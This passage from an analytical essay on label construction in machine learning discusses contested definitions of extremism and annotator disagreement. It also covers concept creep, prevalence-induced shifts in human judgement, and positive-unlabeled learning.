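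So neither term is essentially contested in Gallie's strict sense, although informed people dispute both. Bowker (2026), in *When I say … essentially contested concept*, makes the general point that not every contested concept qualifies. "Extremist" may be a loose name for several things, such as inciting violence and wanting to abolish elections, and a developer could remove some of the disagreement by labeling these separately. People would still argue about whether someone who wants to abolish elections peacefully belongs on a list of extremists.

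### People respond to their labels

People, unlike diseases and shellfish, can know how they are classified. In *The Looping Effects of Human Kinds* (1995), the philosopher Ian Hacking argues that classifying people can change how they behave and see themselves, until the old description no longer fits and experts have to revise it. He calls this the looping effect. One of his main examples is multiple personality. Psychiatrists began to diagnose it more often in the 1970s, and more unhappy people began to show the symptoms their doctors expected. By Hacking's account, the early patients had two or three personalities, but within about a decade the average was 17, and doctors came to look for this too.

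The label "extremist" could have a similar effect. A young man whose college and friends drop him after someone reports him may find that only real extremists still want his company. Y* itself would then have changed, and a model trained on his record would seem to have been right all along. A group could also read the official definition and soften its language just enough to fall outside it. Hacking traces the histories of particular categories but doesn't estimate how strong the effect is, so his work gives a reason to keep rechecking a label but can't show how quickly it will go out of date.

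### Three people and two definitions

The glossary of the UK government's 2011 *Prevent Strategy* defines extremism as "vocal or active opposition to fundamental British values". These values include democracy, the rule of law, individual liberty, and respect and tolerance for other faiths and beliefs. The definition also covers calls for the death of members of the armed forces.

The UK government's *New definition of extremism (2024)* replaced this with "the promotion or advancement of an ideology based on violence, hatred or intolerance". The ideology must also aim to destroy other people's fundamental rights, to overturn or undermine liberal parliamentary democracy, or intentionally to create "a permissive environment" in which others can do either. Merely holding a belief, protesting lawfully or seeking constitutional change by democratic means does not count. Assessors look first for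 intention. If that is unclear, they look for a pattern, typically three or more instances of extreme behaviour in six months.

Consider three invented people.

Grace writes a blog arguing that elections produce bad governments and that a panel of experts should rule instead. She wants Parliament to vote for the change, and she has no hostility towards anyone.

Tom has a podcast. In the past five months he has done four friendly interviews with members of a group that excuses attacks on MPs. He never challenges them, but says on air that he personally supports democracy and the rule of law.

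Neil wants one-party rule. Every week he posts that soldiers who defend Parliament deserve to die and urges his readers to threaten them until they desert.

| Person | 2011 definition | 2024 definition |
|---|---|---|
| Grace | Positive: she openly opposes democracy | Negative: she seeks change by democratic means |
| Tom | Negative: he voices no opposition to the listed values | Positive, if he intends to help the group |
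| Neil | Positive | Positive |

Each definition produces two positive examples, so a developer who compared only the totals would see no change. But the new wording leaves out Grace and brings in Tom, so only Neil is positive under both. This helps to explain how two conflicting descriptions of the new wording can both be right. The UK government describes it as narrower than before, while Lowe, in *New UK Definition of Extremism*, argues that some of its terms appear to widen the category to groups that people would not normally associate with extremism.

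Tom's label depends on his motive. If he only wants a bigger audience, he should be labelled negative despite the same four interviews, because the guidance says that people without extremist aims may do things that look similar. His podcast archive lists dates and guests but not motives, so a developer would be tempted to count interviews and apply the rule of three in six months. That would make the count the operational definition, although the government describes the rule as a flexible yardstick. If Neil had posted only once, in grief after a British air strike killed his cousin, the 2011 clause about the armed forces would still cover him, but the 2024 definition probably would not.

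Neither definition was meant for training a classifier. The 2011 glossary includes a warning that its definitions are not always authoritative elsewhere, and a speaker at Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called the entry more a summary than a definition. Government departments use the 2024 version to avoid giving extremists funding, legitimacy or a platform. A department can reverse a wrong decision about a meeting more easily than the police can reverse a wrong entry in a database.

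The 2024 definition at least has a known author. Conservative ministers issued it as guidance rather than an Act of Parliament, and the Labour government has kept it. A minister told peers in February 2026 that there were no plans to change it, according to Parallel Parliament's *Counter-Extremism Strategy Debate* (2026). In *Protecting what matters*, the UK government promises to embed the definition across government and work with the police to apply it consistently. Support from two governments gives the definition some democratic standing, but it doesn't show that the people most likely to be labeled had much say. John Holmwood, a sociologist and critic of the Prevent programme, complained to Middle East Eye that Labour had simply adopted its predecessor's counter-extremism initiatives.

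People still argue about who counts as an extremist. In November 2026, Christian Today's *Leaked Home Office report links 'Christian extremism' to traditionalist beliefs* described an internal paper that reportedly lists concerns about immigration and multiculturalism among the characteristics associated with "Christian extremism". Having such concerns is not extremism under the 2024 definition. A developer short of positive examples might still use a list like this to find some, which would make an associated characteristic part of the label.

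### Whose answers become the label

Developers usually pay annotators to label online comments, and the annotators often disagree. *The Ghost Annotator* (Lai, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) reports how often they disagreed in four datasets used for content moderation.

| Dataset and scale | Average annotators per item | All gave the same answer | No answer got more than half the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
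| Attitudes: hate speech, 5 points | 5.5 | 1.9% | 63.2% |
| CADE: acceptability, 4 points | 5.7 | 11.4% | 34.3% |
| Disentangling: offensiveness, 5 points | 32.3 | 0.5% | 59.9% |
| MHS: violence, 5 points | 5.9 | 36.3% | 35.4% |

These figures make the disagreement look somewhat worse than it is. A 3 and a 4 count as different answers, although the two annotators may have had much the same reaction. Unanimity is also unlikely in a large group. If 32 annotators each independently gave the usual answer 90 per cent of the time, they would all agree on only about 3 per cent of items. The last column is a better measure, and it shows that at least a third of the items in every dataset had no majority answer, so a developer who wants a single label has to get it some other way.

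Suppose 100 annotators judge whether a comment about an ethnic minority is hateful. Twenty of them belong to that minority, and 16 of those 20 say yes. Of the other 80, 24 say yes.

| Method | Share saying "hateful" | Training label |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of all 100 | 40% | 0 |
| Keep the distribution | 40% | 0.4 |
| Jury with half its seats for the minority | 55% | 1 |
| Minority annotators only | 80% | 1 |

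Nobody changes their mind between the rows. If s is the share of seats that go to the minority, the expected share of "hateful" votes is

0.8s + 0.3(1 − s),

which passes one half when s is above 0.4. A majority vote may look neutral, but it is also a jury, in which the minority has a fifth of the seats because of how someone recruited the annotators.

Keeping the distribution means training the model to predict 0.4 rather than 0 or 1. This preserves more information, but a moderator still has to leave the comment up or take it down. If leaving up a hateful comment is twice as bad as removing a harmless one, the threshold rule from the first section sets the cut-off at one third, so the moderator should take the comment down. But that rule is meant for uncertainty about a fact, and here 0.4 may mean that 40 of 100 annotators are sure the comment is hateful and the other 60 are sure it isn't.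 In *Ethics Whitepaper*, Ungless, Vitsakis and colleagues (2024) prefer distributions to a single "gold" label, but warn that they leave little room for more nuanced minority perspectives. In this example, 0.4 doesn't show that most of the minority annotators agree.

The jury in the table follows an idea from *Jury Learning* (2022) by Gordon and colleagues. Their system learns to predict how each annotator would label a new comment, using the text and the annotator's past answers and background. The person running the system then decides who sits on the jury and in what proportions. The system draws annotators to fill the seats, predicts their answers and combines them, repeating the draw so that the result doesn't depend on a single panel. When content moderators designed juries for the study, their choices changed 14 per cent of the classifications.

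The method requires someone to state whose views count, which an ordinary majority vote does not. It can't show that their choice is fair, and a platform that wanted to remove fewer comments could pick a more tolerant jury. The jurors' votes are also predictions, which are likely to be less reliable for groups with few annotators. Ungless and colleagues point out that methods based on annotators' backgrounds rely on the assumption that people who share a characteristic, such as gender, will label alike, and that the evidence for this varies between datasets and tasks. They also recommend working directly with affected communities to define the labels, which a jury only applies.

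### Predictions that critics would not make

All these methods assume that someone should build the classifier. Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan dispute this for a large class of systems in *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023). These systems use machine learning to predict a person's future and help decide how to treat that person, as when a court uses a risk score. After searching 387 reports, articles and web pages, they chose eight consequential systems to study and found that the same set of objections applied to all eight.

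One objection is that the label does not match what the decision-maker cares about. Others are that accurate predictions may not lead to good decisions, that the people in the training data differ from those the system will be used on, and that social outcomes are hard to predict. Systems may also work worse for some groups, people may change their behaviour to get a better score, and a proper right of appeal would use up much of the time and money automation was supposed to save. Redesigning the systems does not easily fix these problems, so Wang and colleagues want developers to have to show that a tool is not harmful before anyone uses it.

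Several of these objections also apply to human decisions. Judges make poor predictions too, and the New York bail simulation suggested that a model could do better despite an imperfect label. But Kleinberg and colleagues could compare the two because people broadly agree on what it means to miss a court date. To compare a model with police officers at spotting future extremists, researchers would first have to choose a definition, and Grace would count as a success for the model under one definition and a mistake under another. The case against prediction is therefore stronger for contested categories than for bail. It does not apply to a classifier that judges whether an existing comment is hateful, because that classifier doesn't predict what anyone will do.

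In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) give a reason to doubt that a right of appeal would correct a bad definition over time. They define contestability narrowly, as giving a person information they can use to demand that a past decision about them be revoked. Whether the model should be used at all is a question of what they call justification, which includes whether its target variable matches the intended construct. The person affected has to find the error in an appeal, while the developers and the institution have to justify using the model.

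If a system flagged Tom, he could appeal by arguing that he gave only two of the four interviews. A counterfactual explanation, which describes a change that would have altered the result, might show him that two fewer interviews would have kept him off the list. That would help him if the system had miscounted. If the count was right, his real complaint is that friendly interviews should not make anyone an extremist, and he could not raise that in an appeal limited to his own case.

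Huang and Grote separate the two because each calls for different information and safeguards, though they acknowledge that others define contestability more broadly. Their distinction is useful, but it makes the procedure for justification very important. They suggest that experts should establish a model's reliability and assure the public of it, which works for error rates. But experts have no similar authority over whether Grace is an extremist. On moral questions, Huang and Grote cite the idea that public institutions should rely on principles citizens share rather than on claims they could reasonably reject. It will be hard to define extremism in a way that meets that standard, which is a good reason to let people challenge the definition itself as well as its application to them.

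### Naming the conception and testing it

People who treat labels as measurements have a good reply to much of this. Jacobs and Wallach accept that some constructs are essentially contested, and ask developers to state which understanding they are using. A developer can name the label "extremist under the 2024 definition" and then apply the usual validity tests, such as whether two trained assessors reach the same answer about Tom, and whether the records show intention or only how many interviews someone gave. A classifier that fails such tests is a bad measure of the 2024 definition, whether or not the definition is a good one.

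This resolves more than critics sometimes allow. It separates people who dispute the facts about Tom from people who dispute the rule, and it gives Y* a fixed meaning, so that specification error becomes something researchers can try to estimate. It also makes rival definitions easy to compare. A developer could label the same thousand cases under both the 2011 and 2024 wordings, publish the list of people whose status changes, and ask the public about cases like Grace's rather than about "extremism" in general. (Language models may make this cheaper, if they really apply the definition they receive.)

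Stating a conception does not give anyone the right to impose it. The 2024 definition also contains disputed terms, such as "intolerance", which the government takes to mean actively repressing others, not just strongly disliking them. Assessors can learn to apply that reading consistently, but their consistency would not show that the reading is right.

When another agency copies the label, it also has to keep the words "under the 2024 definition" attached. An officer who sees Tom's name listed only under "extremist" would not know that he was listed because of four interviews, or that an earlier definition would have left him out.

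## Do definitions of a positive case widen over time?

A category can also change while its name stays the same. Suppose a developer trains a classifier on a school's record of bullied pupils, in which the share of pupils marked "bullied" doubles over ten years. Bullying may have doubled. Or teachers may have started to use the word for insults sent by phone, as most other people have. Or they may mean the same thing by the word as before, but name-calling now looks worse to them because fights have become rare. Or the school may have dropped from its form the requirement that the behaviour happened more than once.

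The number of positive labels can grow because there are more real cases, or because the label has widened through a change in the word's public meaning, the judge's threshold or the written rule. In each case, the developer sees only more 1s in the label column. In the notation of the first section, a new meaning changes Y*, the category people have in mind. A lower threshold doesn't change Y* but raises b(x), the chance that a case outside the category gets a positive label. A new rule changes how people assign Y, usually on a known date.

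### Changes in what words mean

In a 2016 article, the psychologist Nick Haslam argued that his profession had for decades been broadening its concepts of harm, including abuse, bullying, trauma, addiction and prejudice. He called this concept creep. A concept creeps horizontally when it comes to include new kinds of cases, and vertically when it comes to include milder ones. *Have the concepts of ‘anxiety’ and ‘depression’ been normalized or pathologized?* illustrates both with bullying, which in the 1970s meant repeated, intentional aggression by a child against a less powerful one. The concept crept horizontally when it was applied to offices, and vertically when repetition was no longer required.

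Histories like this show that some concepts have widened, but a researcher who goes looking for widening concepts will find some. Vylomova and Haslam (2021), in *Semantic changes in harm-related concepts in English*, ran a more systematic test on 825,628 abstracts from psychology journals and about 254,000 texts of general English, all from 1970 to 2017. They trained a model that represents each word as a list of numbers, so that words used in similar contexts get similar numbers. For each concept and decade, they drew 50 sentences at random and averaged the numbers for the words around the concept, up to nine on each side. They then compared every pair of sentences. If v₁ to v₅₀ are the averages, the measure is

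mean cosine similarity = average of cos(vᵢ, vⱼ) over all 1,225 pairs,

and a lower value means that the word appears in more varied contexts. They repeated the draw ten times.

| Concept | Psychology abstracts | General English |
|---|---|---|
| Addiction | Gradually broader since the 1970s | Slightly broader since the 1990s |
| Bullying | Broader in the 2000s, narrower in the 2010s | Little change |
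| Harassment | Broader in the 1990s, then stable | Broader in the 2000s |
| Prejudice | Narrower in the 2010s | Still broadening |
| Trauma | Only slightly broader | Some broadening, partly due to uneven data |

The study's abstract describes most of the concepts as becoming "broader and milder", but its conclusion more cautiously calls the trends neither consistent nor linear. People can also talk about something far more often without defining it more loosely. The frequency of "trauma" in psychology abstracts rose faster than that of the other four words, yet its breadth hardly changed. *Concept Creep and Psychiatrization* cites a similar rise, starting around 1980, in the frequency of moral language about harm in Google's collection of books.

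Even a real increase in variety is hard to interpret. In the psychology abstracts, the words closest to "addiction" included "heroin" and "narcotic" in the 1980s, and "internet" and "gaming" by the 2010s. This resembles horizontal creep, but psychologists in 1980 could not have excluded smartphone addiction from the definition, because smartphones did not exist. A developer needs to know whether the same case would get a different label today, and the words around a term do not show that.

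The evidence for vertical creep, in which concepts of harm come to cover milder cases, is weaker. Researchers have looked for it by checking whether the words near a concept become less emotionally intense over time. *A Multidimensional Framework for Evaluating Lexical Semantic Change with Social Science Applications* (2024) describes the results for anxiety, depression, grief, stress and trauma as mixed. *Have the concepts of ‘anxiety’ and ‘depression’ been normalized or pathologized?* found that the words around those two concepts had become more severe, contrary to its prediction. The concepts could still have come to cover milder cases while the language around them became more clinical, but these results don't support a general rule of vertical creep.

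### Who has a broad concept of terrorism

Most research on concept creep has studied categories that matter more to the political left, a limitation Haslam and colleagues acknowledged in a 2020 review. In *Do Concepts Creep to the Left and the Right?*, Harper, Purser and Baguley added terrorism, sexual deviance and personal responsibility. In their first study, 592 British adults, with roughly equal numbers of liberals, moderates and conservatives, rated how well examples fitted each category, from 0 to 100. The examples of terrorism ranged from shooting a politician to occupying a national museum, forcing it to close for the day. They ran a second study in the United States.

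Harper and colleagues found that how broadly people define a concept depends on the concept as well as the person. Both liberals and conservatives can have broad concepts, and conservatives tend to have broader ones for topics that matter more to them, including terrorism, although there were exceptions. The study did not follow people over time, which Harper and colleagues point out would be necessary to measure whether definitions widen.

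Their result still suggests that a label can widen without any annotator changing their mind. Suppose 30 per cent of liberals and 60 per cent of conservatives would call the museum protest terrorism. On a team with equal numbers of each, 45 per cent would vote for that label. If the firm then recruits elsewhere and the team becomes four-fifths conservative, the share rises to 54 per cent and the majority label changes to terrorism. A developer who compared labels from before and after might mistake this for concept creep.

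### Changes in written rules

Changes to written rules are the easiest to document. Harper and colleagues mention that the criteria for depression no longer exclude people who are grieving, and that the criteria for post-traumatic stress now allow a wider range of causes. Vylomova and Haslam cite research showing that psychiatrists have relaxed the criteria for some conditions. A classifier trained on diagnoses made before and after such a change learns from two definitions.

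But rules also narrow, as Nevada's did for at-risk pupils, or bring in some people while leaving out others, as the British government's 2024 definition of extremism does. Developers can also widen a working definition without publishing a new rule, as they reportedly did with "Hamas operative". If a published rule has a date, a developer can at least relabel the old cases or train only on the new ones, but a gradual change in judgement has no date that separates old cases from new.

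### Blue dots, threatening faces and unethical proposals

*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) reports seven experiments on how people's judgements change when the thing they are looking for becomes rare. In the first, students at Harvard saw 1,000 dots, one at a time for half a second each, and pressed a key to say whether each was blue. The colours ran in small steps from very purple to very blue. Half of the first 200 dots came from the blue end of the range. That share stayed the same for one group, while for the other it fell in stages to 6 per cent by the 351st dot and remained there.

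The first group judged the last 200 dots the same way it had judged the first 200. The second group began to call some dots blue that it had earlier called not blue. The change affected dots near the middle of the range, and people still agreed about the extremes. Levari and colleagues call this prevalence-induced concept change.

The researchers then tried to prevent this shift. They told people that blue dots would definitely become less common. They asked people to judge a dot the same way if they saw it again, and offered some of them a bonus for doing so. They also made the drop in blue dots sudden. The shift occurred each time. When blue dots became more common instead, people became stricter about what counted as blue.

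The same thing happened with more complex judgements. In the sixth experiment, participants decided whether computer-generated faces were a threat, and as threatening faces became rare, they began to judge milder faces as threats. In the seventh, participants acted as an ethics board, approving or rejecting short research proposals that earlier raters had placed on a scale from ethical to unethical. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant, describe it as a remedy for itching, and record their reaction when it made them itch. As clearly unethical proposals became rare, participants rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

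| Task and condition | People analysed | Share of targets | Coefficient (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dots | 21 | 50% to 6% | 12.5 (8.9 to 16.1) |
| Dots, with a warning | 39 | 50% to 6% | 21.7 (17.8 to 25.8) |
| Dots, no instruction | 91 in the whole experiment | 50% to 6% | 22.0 (18.4 to 25.5) |
| Dots, asked to be consistent | same experiment | 50% to 6% | 27.8 (23.7 to 31.9) |
| Dots, asked and offered a bonus | same experiment | 50% to 6% | 15.3 (12.1 to 18.4) |
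| Dots, sudden drop | 37 | 50% to 6% | 15.3 (11.0 to 19.5) |
| Dots, rising share | 22 | 6% to 50% | −8.1 (−12.3 to −4.1) |
| Faces | 48 | 50% to 6% | 4.8 (3.1 to 6.5) |
| Research proposals | 84 | 33% to 4% | 5.1 (3.1 to 7.1) |

The number of people in each row includes the comparison group, whose share stayed stable. The coefficient comes from a logistic regression and measures how differently the two groups' answers changed over the trials, depending on where an item lay on the scale, with zero meaning no difference. The coefficient does not translate directly into a number of extra dots, and comparing dots with proposals is risky because their scales differ.

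The intervals are well away from zero, so the shift is unlikely to be due to chance, although most experiments were small and every participant was a Harvard student. The bonus was a weak test of whether money helps, because it was $10 for the five most consistent participants. Even so, the coefficient was significantly smaller for people who could win the bonus than for those given no instruction. Levari and colleagues are right that the bonus did not remove the effect, but it may have reduced it.

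### When people become stricter instead

Research on airport screeners and radiologists, who also look for rare things, had found the opposite. In a simulated baggage search, people missed a far larger share of guns and knives when these appeared in 2 per cent of bags than in half. Much of this low-prevalence effect comes from people becoming less willing to call an unclear shape a weapon.

Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, found that whether a category widens or narrows as examples become rarer depends largely on whether people learn if each answer was right. They analysed 51 people who judged blue and purple dots both with and without this feedback, as the share of blue dots fell from 50 to 10 per cent. Without feedback, people called more of the ambiguous dots blue. With feedback, they called fewer blue and also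 rejected some of the bluest dots. In a pilot study, the effect was 1.2 standard deviations with feedback and 0.6 without. A second experiment, in which 48 people judged whether shapes were rounded or bumpy, gave similar results.

Their explanation is that people without feedback notice themselves pressing "no" again and again, suspect that they have become too strict, and compensate, whereas people with feedback notice their mistakes. Suppose an annotator wrongly flags 10 per cent of harmless comments and misses 10 per cent of hateful ones. If half of 100 comments are hateful, the annotator makes five mistakes of each kind. If only ten are hateful, the annotator makes nine false alarms and one miss, so nearly all the corrections are for flagging too much.

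Becoming stricter is sensible for a baggage screener, because a vague shape is less likely to be a gun when guns are rare. It makes less sense for a contested category. If two annotators read a comment in full and disagree about whether it is hateful, knowing how common hateful comments are elsewhere doesn't help them decide.

The order of the tasks also mattered. In the experiment with shapes, people who started with feedback did not widen the category after the feedback stopped, and seemed to keep the stricter standard they had just learned. Training with corrected examples might therefore keep annotators from widening a category for a while, but it could make them too strict. The feedback would still reflect someone's judgment, since a moderation team's supervisor would have to decide what counts as hate speech, just as the experimenters decided where blue began.

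### Later experiments

Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (2025), review the later studies and doubt that the widening is universal. Adults and children shifted the boundaries between emotions when feedback stopped and the mix of faces changed. Young women judging women's bodies also showed the effect, but young men judging thin male bodies did not. Albrecht and Spektor infer that the effect depends on social expectations. However, according to the title of the study of men, a change in the share of muscular bodies did affect their judgements, so the difference may depend on which feature men pay attention to.

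Fingerprint examiners are closer to professional labelers. Lyu and colleagues report that when matching prints became rare, examiners grew stricter if they received feedback and did not shift if they received none. Training or a clearer standard may have kept their judgements stable, but one study of a specialised task is not enough to tell which.

One explanation for the widening is that people judge each case by its rank among the cases they have recently seen and by its position between the extremes. If most of the dots are purple, a middling dot ranks among the bluest. Albrecht and Spektor describe a 2022 study in which Levari also extended the range of the rarer category so that ambiguous items kept their relative position, and the effect shrank or disappeared. A project could try the same thing by regularly giving annotators a few extreme examples.

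Albrecht and Spektor also trained a small neural network on a sequence in which one category became rare. The network found only 61 per cent of the few rare cases in a test, and they conclude that it had shifted in the opposite direction to people. But the result may not show a shift. The number of rare cases in the test suggests that the researchers assigned labels partly at random near the midpoint, so that some inputs on the common side were labeled as rare. If so, a network whose boundary had not moved would also find about 60 per cent of them. The experiment is therefore poor evidence about whether a classifier adds its own drift to that of its labelers.

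### Measuring drift among annotators

A team can measure drift by secretly showing annotators some cases twice. Zamaraeva, Gudé and colleagues (2026) did this in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, a study of whether language technology researchers now overuse the phrase "rather than". Two of the team marked 1,000 uses of the phrase as annoying or legitimate without knowing which papers were old and which were recent. The label "annoying" is relevant here, although it isn't a social category, because it depends on the annotator's own reaction and nobody could tell the annotators whether an answer was right.

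Two annotators labeled the uses in two batches. In each batch, 40 early uses appeared again later under new identifiers. One annotator gave the same label to 61 of the 80 repeated uses and the other to 67. Both were fairly inconsistent, but that alone doesn't show drift. An annotator who is merely unsure should change about as many labels from legitimate to annoying as from annoying to legitimate. One annotator changed three labels to annoying and four from it. The other changed two to annoying and none from it, which is too few to show a trend.

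The second annotator labeled 5.6 per cent of uses in recent papers "annoying" in the first batch (about 14 of 250) and 10.0 per cent in the next (about 40 of 400), which they labeled on a different day. This increase could be drift, but chance alone would produce a difference that large roughly one time in twenty. The other annotator's rate stayed at about 11.5 per cent in both batches, then reached 17.9 per cent for recent papers in a separate set labeled later. This annotator also reported becoming more sensitive to the phrase.

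Falling prevalence does not explain the increase between the batches. Zamaraeva and colleagues knew of Levari's experiments and so kept some older papers in the second batch, but it still had a larger share of recent papers, which had more annoying uses, than the first. Given Levari's result, we would expect the annotator to become stricter about which uses count as annoying. Practice, tiredness or irritation with the task seems a more likely explanation for the increase.

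The repeated cases could not have revealed this jump, because each one was repeated within the same batch. A project that lasts for months should also repeat cases across sessions and count the label changes in each direction. If 12 labels changed to positive and three to negative, a split that uneven would occur by chance only about 4 per cent of the time.

### From the laboratory to a training set

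These findings apply most directly to labels that people assign one case at a time with little feedback, as in comment moderation and, to some extent, doctors' diagnoses and caseworkers' refusals. A label such as "90 days late on a loan" doesn't depend on anyone's sense of proportion, so it can widen only if someone changes the rule or the way the lender records payments.

Even where judgement matters, a shift in threshold may be less important than the change in prevalence that caused it. Suppose a platform labels 1,000 comments in each of two years. The number of clearly hateful comments falls from 300 in the first year to 40 in the second, while the number of borderline comments stays at 200. Annotators always mark the clearly hateful ones as positive.

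| | Borderline comments marked positive | Positive examples | Borderline share of positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 30% | 360 | 17% |
| Second year, same threshold | 30% | 100 | 60% |
| Second year, lower threshold | 50% | 140 | 71% |

Most of the change in the classifier's training data would happen even if the annotators were perfectly consistent. Their lower threshold adds to the change and makes the platform's progress look smaller, because positive labels fall by 61 per cent instead of 72 per cent.

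The direction of any shift is hard to predict for a real project. Annotators may apply the label more broadly as hateful comments grow rare, or more narrowly if a supervisor keeps correcting their false alarms. They might also apply it more narrowly if an existing classifier selects suspicious comments for them to review, because hateful comments would then be more common in their work. Feedback in practice usually comes late and covers only some cases, and Lyu and colleagues say the effects of such feedback are unknown. They suggest adding cases with known answers to experts' work. For a contested category, the "known" answer would have to come from a stated definition.

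A label can also change a great deal without widening. For example, the diabetes researcher replaced a heart outcome with a kidney outcome that was easier to predict.

Widening a definition is sometimes justified. Haslam acknowledges in his abstract, which Haidt (2016) reproduced in *The Most Dangerous Creep On Campus*, that conceptual change is often well motivated. Early psychological definitions of prejudice covered only open hostility towards ethnic or racial groups, so a classifier trained on them would have missed a landlord who turned away gay couples. Harper and colleagues cite the argument that looser diagnostic criteria allow people who would otherwise have suffered alone to get treatment. Researchers also improved on the old heart-risk score by widening its label to include heart failure.

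The school could give its teachers 200 old files to label again, with the original labels hidden. If they now marked many more pupils as bullied, the developer would know that the standard had changed. The school would still have to decide whether teachers had missed cases before or were marking too many now.

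## What a classifier learns from a few known members

The school's teachers can open any pupil's file and decide whether the pupil was bullied, but an agency looking for members of a secret organisation can't do that. It usually has a short list of people it believes to be members, plus phone or travel records for everybody else. It has no list of people it knows to be outside the organisation.

### Known positives and everybody else

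Positive-unlabeled learning trains a classifier on some known positives and a large pool of cases whose status is unknown. Many ordinary databases have this form. Medical records list diagnosed diseases, but a patient without a diabetes diagnosis may have the disease and never have seen a doctor (Bekker and Davis, *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, 2018). Records of animal sightings have the same gap, because a species may live in places where nobody has recorded it (*In-Context Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, 2026).

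Elkan and Noto (2008) encountered the problem in a database of proteins that help pass signals across cell membranes. A biologist asked for proteins that don't do this can only answer "all other proteins", but some of those belong in the database and nobody has added them yet. In *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, Elkan and Noto worked out what happens if a developer trains an ordinary classifier to tell the known positives from everything else anyway.

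Let y be 1 for a real member and 0 for anyone else, and let s be 1 for a person on the agency's list and 0 for anyone else. (In the notation of the first section, y is the construct Y* and s is the label Y.) Elkan and Noto assume that everyone on the list is a real member and that the list is a random draw from all members, so every member has the same chance, c, of being on it, whatever their features. Their result then follows in three steps.

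1. Only members are on the list, so anyone on it is both a member and listed: P(s = 1 | x) = P(y = 1 and s = 1 | x).
2. The chance of both is the chance of being a member times the chance that such a member is listed: P(y = 1 | x) · P(s = 1 | y = 1, x).
3. Under the random-draw assumption, the second of these factors is c for everyone.

Therefore

P(s = 1 | x) = c · P(y = 1 | x).

This is the equation from the first section with a(x) = c and b(x) = 0. A classifier trained on the list gives scores that are too low by a constant factor, so it still ranks people in the right order.

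In the following invented population, each person's phone shows at most one of two calling patterns, M and G. The office staff work for the organisation's public offices but are not members.

| Group | People | Show pattern M | Show pattern G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 10,000 | 3,000 (30%) | 2,000 (20%) |
| Office staff | 20,000 | 400 (2%) | 12,000 (60%) |
| Others | 970,000 | 4,850 (0.5%) | 4,850 (0.5%) |
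| Everyone | 1,000,000 | 8,250 (0.825%) | 18,850 (1.885%) |

Of the people who show M, 36.4 per cent are members, compared with 10.6 per cent of those who show G. If the agency knows 200 members, drawn at random, c is 2 per cent. The classifier will score people with pattern M at 0.73 per cent and people with pattern G at 0.21 per cent. These are poor estimates of anyone's chance of being a member, but an agency that only wants to know whom to look at first can use them as they are.

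To turn the classifier's scores into probabilities of membership, an agency has to divide them by c, the share of members who are listed, which it doesn't know. Elkan and Noto's preferred estimate of c is the average score of listed people held back from training. In a trial on artificial data, the estimate was 0.193 and the true value was 0.2. However, their proof assumes that a listed person's features make membership certain, so the estimate works only if the features nearly determine who is a member. In the invented population they don't, and the average score of the 200 listed members would be about 0.27 per cent instead of 2 per cent. The agency would conclude that the organisation had some 75,000 members when it has 10,000.

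Elkan and Noto tested their methods on proteins, using 2,453 records from their database and 4,906 others chosen at random from a general one. An earlier manual search had found that 348 of the 4,906 belonged with the first group, so they could check which of the unlabeled cases were positive, which an intelligence agency can rarely do. Their methods did better than the best previous one.

### When the known members are the conspicuous ones

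The assumption that known members are a random draw is convenient but often false. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (Bekker, Robberechts and Davis, 2018) states that most data of this kind suffer from selection bias, for example because the labeled cases were easier to obtain or more obviously positive. An agency tends to know the members who give speeches, get arrested or call someone it is already watching.

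Write e(x) for the chance that a member with features x is on the list. The score is now

P(s = 1 | x) = e(x) · P(y = 1 | x),

and what goes wrong depends on how e(x) varies. Bekker and Davis show that one common pattern does no harm to the ranking. If the clearest cases are also the likeliest to get a label, as when doctors diagnose patients with obvious symptoms more often, both factors rise together and people stay in the right order. The scores of less typical members are too low, though, so dividing everyone's score by the same c will not give correct probabilities.

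The ranking can fail when members are conspicuous for some other reason. Suppose that members with pattern G handle publicity, and that the agency knows 10 per cent of them but only 1 per cent of members with pattern M. People with pattern G then score 1.06 per cent and people with pattern M score 0.36 per cent, so the classifier ranks G first even though everyone on the list is a member. In this population, the order reverses once members with pattern G are more than about 3.4 times as likely to be known as members with pattern M.

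The agency cannot discover this from its own data. A score of 1 per cent could belong to people who have a 10 per cent chance of being members and, if they are members, a 10 per cent chance of being known. It could equally belong to people for whom those chances are 50 and 2 per cent. *Joint empirical risk minimization for instance-dependent positive-unlabeled data* (2023) describes separating the two factors as "clearly impossible in general". Any method that separates them needs assumptions or information from outside the data.

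### What newer methods need

One option is to assume a shape for both factors. *Double logistic regression approach to biased positive-unlabeled data* (Furmańczyk, Mielniczuk and colleagues, 2022) proves that the data can determine both if each follows a logistic curve (an S-shaped curve common in statistics) with its own parameters. The logistic shape is a strong assumption about how an agency comes to know people. The product of the two curves is the same in either order, so someone still has to say which curve describes membership and which describes being noticed.

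Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues (2026), in *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence*, use extra information instead of assuming a shape. For each known positive, they need r, the probability that a case with those features is positive. They train a first classifier to estimate u, the probability that a case with those features is on the list, and then weight each known positive by r/u when training the final model. Since u = e(x) · r, where e(x) is the probability that a positive case with those features is on the list, the weight equals 1/e(x), which corrects for some positives being more likely to be listed than others.

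In the publicity example, the list contains 30 members with pattern M and 200 with pattern G. Each M member has a weight of 100 and each G member a weight of 10, so they count as 3,000 and 2,000 members, which matches the table. In theory, the ranking will be right even if the values of r are inaccurate, as long as they put the cases in the right order. But weighting cannot make up for a kind of member who is missing from the list.

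Supplying r is the hard part. An analyst may be certain that a particular listed man is a member, but r is the chance that a stranger with the same phone records would be one, which is what the agency built the classifier to find out. In their main experiments, Kumagai and colleagues took r from a model trained on 10,000 fully labeled cases, but anyone with that many labeled cases could train an ordinary classifier instead. This was a reasonable way to test the mathematics under controlled conditions, and their method was the best or statistically tied with the best on all six datasets. On the diabetes dataset, however, its AUC was 0.734, while treating every unlabeled case as negative gave 0.736. They also tried confidence values from human annotators on two sets of images. On one set, nearly all the values were close to 1, and the method did no better than a version without them.

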